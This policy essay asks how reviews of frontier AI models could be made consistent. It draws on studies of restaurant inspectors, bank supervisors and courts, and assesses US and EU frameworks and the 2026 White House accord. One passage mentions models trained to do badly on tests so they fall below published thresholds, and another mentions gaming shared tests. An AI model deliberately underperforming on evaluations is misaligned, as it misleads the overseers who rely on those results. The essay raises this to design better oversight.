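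Justice Robert Jackson, in a dissent joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem the agency had never faced. He objected more seriously that the SEC could punish such purchases or overlook them as it liked, for reasons that "remain locked in its own breast". The SEC had declined to adopt a general ban because it thought one would be unfair in some cases. Without one, the next company's managers couldn't know in advance whether they could keep their shares.

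Scholars have debated whether agencies should set standards by writing rules or by deciding individual cases since at least 1965, when the law professor David Shapiro compared the two methods. With a rule, everyone affected can usually comment beforehand, and the same requirement applies to all of them from the same date. In an individual case, the agency may hear only the parties, and the first company is held to a standard that nobody had announced. But officials who decide cases see real facts before they commit themselves, and can correct a mistake in the next case without rewriting a rule.

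An early rule makes risk limits more consistent, but deciding case by case may make them more accurate until officials have learned enough to write a good rule. Suppose an early rule sets every company's limit too loose by a factor of three. If officials instead decide case by case, and half their limits are too loose by a factor of two and half too strict by the same factor, each limit is closer to the right one, but the loosest is four times the strictest.

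Congress sometimes decides whether an agency must act through general rules or individual orders. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, note that the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule, while the commission that hears workplace safety disputes can impose penalties only through individual orders. In a later version of the article, they argue that lawyers have read too much into the 1947 Chenery II decision, and point out that only four justices supported the Court's reasoning (Lawson and Postell, 2024). They want courts to presume that agencies lack the power to make law through individual cases, because that power raises serious constitutional questions. Their argument is about who may make law in the United States, so it doesn't settle whether rules or individual orders give more consistent results.

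### What precedent needs, and what AI reviews have

Precedent can only guide later decisions if people know the reasons for earlier ones. A judge can't distinguish an earlier case without knowing which facts decided it. Developers give some of their reasons in system cards, but seldom the limit that decided the case. In European reviews, the reasons are known mainly to the AI Office, which receives the written justifications. The reasons behind the US government's reviews are mostly unavailable because the framework for them is unpublished.

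For decisions to converge, similar facts must also recur. The construction cases were often nearly identical, and courts still disagreed after 35 years. Each frontier model differs from the last, and developers replace their tests and thresholds after a handful of decisions, about the stage when state courts were most erratic. The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to meeting this condition with its common tests, but it makes no release decisions that could serve as precedents.

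Some questions recur, however. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both chose the stricter safeguards when they couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and both published their reasons. OpenAI may have reached its answer independently, but precedent could work across companies on questions like this because they don't depend on the details of a particular model.

Finally, some higher body must resolve conflicts. A state's highest court can do this for that state's lower courts, but no court does it for all the states on questions of state law. A developer's leadership can likewise settle disagreements within the company, but nobody has that authority over all developers. Guidance from the international network of AI institutes is like the Supreme Court's shipping decision, because reviewers may choose whether to follow it. The AI Office could come closer to a supreme court for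 models sold in the EU if it published its rulings.

AI reviewers therefore resemble the courts of separate states, except that they have fewer cases to work from and the facts before them are less stable. Disagreement between reviewers also matters more, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, while a homeowner in Utah can't choose Colorado's law.

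## Which institutional designs make separate reviews consistent?

Two restaurant inspectors sometimes judge the same restaurant, and two bank supervisors the same bank, so researchers can measure how much their judgments differ and what makes them more consistent. State courts rarely hear the same dispute, so nobody can be sure that two of them would decide it alike.

### Two inspectors in one kitchen

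Food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, all enforce one health code. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial of whether checking each other's work would make them apply it more consistently. Half the inspectors, chosen at random, took part in the checks. According to Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*, they spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague, taking turns to conduct the inspection and scoring violations separately. Each pair then discussed their differences. In weekly meetings, staff used the disagreements to identify the difficult parts of the code and write guidance on them.

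The two inspectors disagreed 60% of the time when looking at the same kitchen, but they may still have agreed about most of what they saw. If a code had 50 items and a pair disagreed about each item only 1.8% of the time, they would differ on at least one item in 60% of visits. A review of a frontier model also involves dozens of separate judgements, so two careful reviewers would seldom produce identical reports.

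Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors from the two groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased recorded violations by 17% to 19% and appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors, so lenient inspectors probably moved towards strict ones more than the reverse. King County has since made peer review standard practice.

Half the staff spent one day in five on the trial, a modest 10% of the department's working time for four months, and less if the joint visits replaced ordinary ones. The trial is better evidence about consistency than about safety, since recording more violations doesn't prove that fewer customers fell ill. The inspectors also worked for one department, which could issue guidance to all of them, whereas frontier developers have no common employer.

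### Two supervisors for one bank

In the 1990s, US law began letting state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so a consistent gap between state and federal ratings must come from the supervisors. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare the ratings, which run from 1 (the best) to 5, from 1996 to 2010.

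Federal supervisors applying the same rules as state supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervisors.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient than federal supervisors mainly because they cared about the local economy, and partly because they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no sign that supervisors were going easy on banks in the hope of a job there. They also think it unlikely that the two were sensibly dividing the work, with one doing quick examinations and the other thorough ones. That would have given state supervisors no reason to reverse federal downgrades. State supervisors were also most lenient relative to federal supervisors when the local economy was weak,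 which is when banks most need a thorough examination.

States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid from the financial crisis. These comparisons are between states that also differ in other ways. The 2013 draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* claimed that inconsistency harms regulation, but the published version says only that it "may" do so.

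State and federal examiners both oversaw a bank in every period until they began taking turns. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became more lenient afterwards. A hypothetical example shows one reason why. Suppose a federal examiner would notice that a bank is in trouble 80% of the time, and a state examiner 40%. If federal examiners came every year, a troubled bank would go undetected through an average of 0.25 examinations. If they alternated with state examiners, it would go undetected through about 0.59, which would delay detection by about four months.

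Both studies suggest that a common text would not be enough to make frontier AI reviews consistent. A developer that reviews its own model loses revenue if it delays a release, which could influence its review just as concern for local jobs can influence a state supervisor. An underfunded government institute may also miss problems that a better-funded one would find.

### Thresholds and baselines that everyone can read

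The bank supervisors differed most over the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that leaves most to judgement. Ho gives a similar example from health codes, which require "adequate spacing" between foods and leave the inspector to decide how much is adequate. Developers' thresholds for "significant" or "meaningful" help with a biological weapon also leave reviewers to decide what qualifies. Publishing a threshold helps reviewers agree only if it is precise enough for two people to apply it the same way.

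Publishing a threshold also makes it harder for a reviewer to move it after seeing a result. The American framework under Executive Order 14409 has no published threshold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The first of De Mooy's five questions for the government is what makes a model subject to review, and she argues that a developer should be able to predict the answer before it finishes training. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or ability, followed by classified tests. Officials would also monitor changes after training and how the developer releases the model, and could update the criteria.

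The main drawback of publishing a threshold is that developers can aim just below it. They might do this by removing a dangerous ability, which is a good result, or by training the model to do badly on the test. If scores are also public, outsiders can at least notice when they cluster just below the threshold. For example, if ten models scored close to a threshold and each was equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all ten falling below it would be about 1 in 1,000.

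Reviewers also need a constant baseline, because a standard based on the latest approved model can drift. A baseline tied to a fixed date, such as the technology of 2023, works for a few years but becomes harder to apply as people forget how they worked without AI. An archived model would be easier to use. Every developer and institute could assess the same old model once a year, as King County's inspectors scored the same kitchen. If one reviewer put the model's yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 5 in 100,000, they would know their methods differed before they argued about a new model. If a reviewer's own estimate doubled from one year to the next without new evidence, its method must have changed. Somebody would have to keep the old model running and persuade its developer to let competitors test it, so an open-weight model would be the easiest choice.

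### Reasons, appeals and deadlines

De Mooy wants every government review to end in one of five decisions:

- the developer may proceed;
- it may proceed with conditions;
- it may deploy the model in a limited way;
- it must wait for a fixed time while reviewers gather more evidence;
- it may not release the model freely, under a legal power that the government names.

Officials would have to explain each decision in writing and tie it to the published standard. Later reviewers could then see which facts mattered, which they need to know to use the decision as precedent. A fixed set of outcomes also makes it possible to count how often each one occurs. De Mooy proposes publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If one company's reviews took an average of 12 days and another's 28, readers could ask why, even without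 seeing classified evidence.

Writing out reasons takes time, and reviewers may keep them vague if they expect them to be published. Officials could reduce the problem by keeping a full version for other cleared reviewers and publishing a shorter one. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions for national security. If officials failed to report, she would require them to notify Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), and she would let the framework lapse if they kept failing.

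Appeals can correct a reviewer who departs from the standard. De Mooy would let a developer appeal to a different government authority, with a written account of the evidence against it. But the American system for disability benefits shows that a right of appeal doesn't make first decisions consistent. Ho reports that in 2013 one judge in the San Francisco Bay Area granted 15% of claims and another more than 90%. Reviewers overturn about two-thirds of the decisions that reach them, but correcting a single case does little for consistency unless the first judge learns from it.

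If only developers could appeal, appeals would also push the standard toward leniency. Suppose reviewers examine 100 models, wrongly refuse ten and wrongly approve ten. If developers appeal all the wrong refusals and win eight, two wrong refusals and all ten wrong approvals remain. There are fewer mistakes in total, but most of those left are dangerous. An appeals body could correct this by also re-examining a random sample of approvals, but that would cost more and annoy developers whose models had already passed.

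Deadlines stop reviewers from treating companies differently by delaying some of them. De Mooy proposes a maximum period, after which a developer could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This favours release when a review is difficult. If reviews took an average of 20 days, with a standard deviation of eight, about one in ten would still be unfinished after 30 days. Those would tend to be the most complicated cases, which may include the most dangerous models. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly, so officials would need to pause the deadline while they waited for information.

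The bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would reverse this default by generally requiring developers to follow the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Officials would have less reason to hurry. Waiting by default seems safer for models that could cause a catastrophe, provided officials have to justify every extension. De Mooy's default suits models that resemble ones already in use.

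### Separating the people who write the standard from the people who apply it

A reviewer who also writes the standard, as the NSA director does under the executive order, can change it to fit the result. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from the government's research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

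The plan also covers how "trusted partners" are chosen for early access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A small water company could then check whether it qualified.

Adding an assessor would take time and money, although the Federation considers the cost manageable. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of developers but less independent of the agency whose threshold they were checking. They could probably still catch technical errors, since an assessor can report a badly designed test without challenging policy.

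People who write standards without reviewing cases need regular reports from reviewers to learn which problems come up in practice. The nuclear industry avoided this disadvantage because senior reviewers wrote the Standard Review Plan themselves. With such reports, the standard writers could revise the standard on a fixed schedule and apply each change only to models that developers submit later, so that nobody could rewrite the rules for a model already under review.

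### Evaluators who see more than one company

Evaluators who work inside several companies can apply the same judgement to competitors, as federal bank examiners do. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it found that one company had released a model with classifiers like those the other had rejected, it would know something neither company knew, but confidentiality might stop it from disclosing this publicly. The companies could agree in advance to let evaluators publish comparisons without the underlying details.

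King County's method would also work here. Two evaluation firms could each assess the same model, write separate conclusions and then compare them. This would cost more than it does for restaurants, because few people have the skills and a single assessment can take months. The benefits may also be smaller than expected. *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* (Ho and Ouellette, 2020) reports a field experiment in which outside experts helped patent examiners. The examiners searched the scientific literature more and granted fewer applications at first, but the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than earlier writers had expected.

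Evaluators could also become too close to the companies they work in. The bank study found no evidence that hopes of a job explained leniency, but bank supervisors are public employees, and an evaluator that needs a developer's permission to enter has more to lose from a harsh report.

### One reviewer, or a choice of reviewers

A single reviewer for all companies would remove the most obvious source of inconsistency and prevent developers from seeking a more favorable reviewer. American banks, by contrast, can choose between state and federal charters, and JPMorgan Chase moved its main bank from a federal charter to a state one and back during the years Agarwal and colleagues studied. They found that differences between state and federal supervisors were related to where banks chose to open or relocate.

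But staff inside one agency can disagree as much as separate agencies do. In New York, one immigration judge granted asylum in 6% of cases and another in 91%, according to Ho, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. Among forty inspectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the share of violations each detected ranged from under 10% to over 60%. A single body reviewing frontier models would need joint assessments and written guidance as much as several would, and its errors would affect every company.

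California legislators have considered a market of private reviewers instead. Senate Bill 813, from 2025, proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits. Several bodies could develop expertise faster than one government office, but developers might choose the most lenient. Suppose five certifiers set their risk limits independently, and the limits vary around a typical value by a factor of two per standard deviation. The loosest of the five would on average permit about 2.2 times as much risk as a typical certifier. If every developer chose it, certification decisions would look consistent, but the standard would be looser than most certifiers thought safe.

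The state could remove the incentive by assigning certifiers at random or in rotation, as the bank schedule does. Rotation would not make the certifiers agree, but it would stop developers from exploiting their differences. It could also reveal those differences, because the same developer would meet several certifiers in turn. Another California bill from 2025, Assembly Bill 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report misconduct. That would help against dishonest auditors, but not against honest ones who are lenient.

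### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that adopts some of these designs. It has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the administration announced no way to enforce them, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

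The administration met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

- each company has until the end of December to set up an internal safety team and engage an outside auditor;
- the companies committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027";
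- each will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same January date.

The companies also agreed to announce, by the end of December, a roadmap for technical controls. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes this part of the statement at greater length. The controls should monitor models in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity and prevent them from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways.

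These commitments will probably make the companies' procedures more alike, but they don't set a limit on risk. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The quoted statement doesn't make clear whether all six companies will share the same "minimum internal standards" or each will write its own.

The accord also asks auditors to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", which means judging each company against its own target. Suppose company A intends its classifiers to block 90% of attacks, and they do. Company B intends its classifiers to block 99.9%, but they block 99%. An auditor would pass A and criticise B, although A lets through ten times as many attacks. To compare the companies, auditors would need a common target as well as access.

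The table sets the accord beside the executive order and De Mooy's proposals.

| | Executive Order 14409 | De Mooy's proposals | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Classified | Public screen, with classified tests | None |
| Who checks the model | The NSA and other agencies | Government reviewers | The company, and an auditor it hires |
| Time limit | 30 days before partners get access | A maximum period, then release by default | None |
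| Reasons | No public reasons required | A written explanation of every decision | Reports to a committee of the board |
| Appeal | No right enforceable in court | To another government authority | None |

The companies have also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". This is the part of the accord most likely to produce a common limit, and it overlaps with the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Both groups would consist of the companies that the standards apply to, which have the technical knowledge and can act quickly but share an interest in limits that their current models already meet. The public would not have much confidence in the standards unless an outside body approved them or at least published its objections.

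### The case for leaving reviews different

If every reviewer uses the same test, they all miss the same dangers. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and five developers release equally dangerous models. With a shared test, there is a 10% chance that all five miss the danger. With five independent tests, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. An attacker needs only one unprotected model, so the shared test looks better at first. With independent tests, however, developers that find the danger can warn the others, whereas if the shared test misses it, no developer knows to look for it. American nuclear plants similarly shared a weakness to fire that went unrecognized until the Browns Ferry fire.

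Developers can also game shared tests by training their models on similar questions. The usual solution is for all reviewers to run a common core of tests, so that their results can be compared, and to add whatever other tests they prefer. The core tests use secret questions that the testers replace regularly. This costs more than a single test, but it keeps most of the benefits of both shared and reviewer-specific tests.

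Another objection is that early rules protect established companies. A $20 million review is 0.04% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can also influence the rules, and only signatories have agreed to attend the accord's meetings on standards. The objection is serious for uniform paperwork but weaker for a uniform risk limit, because a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's. Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests or by requiring the full review only for models above a certain level of ability.

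Rules written too early can also make mistakes permanent. The nuclear regulators applied their testing requirement for diesel generators to many plants before learning that the tests were wearing the machines out. Defenders of America's two-part banking system make a similar case for variety, arguing that state supervisors know local conditions and that competition between supervisors gets rid of unnecessary rules. Agarwal and colleagues' results count against this, at least for routine examinations, because the lenient supervisors seem to have delayed action on banks that needed it. But they studied an established industry, where people already knew what a failing bank looked like. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, so the argument for trying different methods is stronger for them.

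Reviewers can learn from different methods only if they can compare the results. King County's inspectors found the confusing parts of their code because two people had scored the same kitchen. Developers could likewise keep their own tests and safeguards, try them on the same archived model each year, and publish what they found. They would still need to agree on how much risk is acceptable, because different limits would expose some people to more risk than others without their consent.
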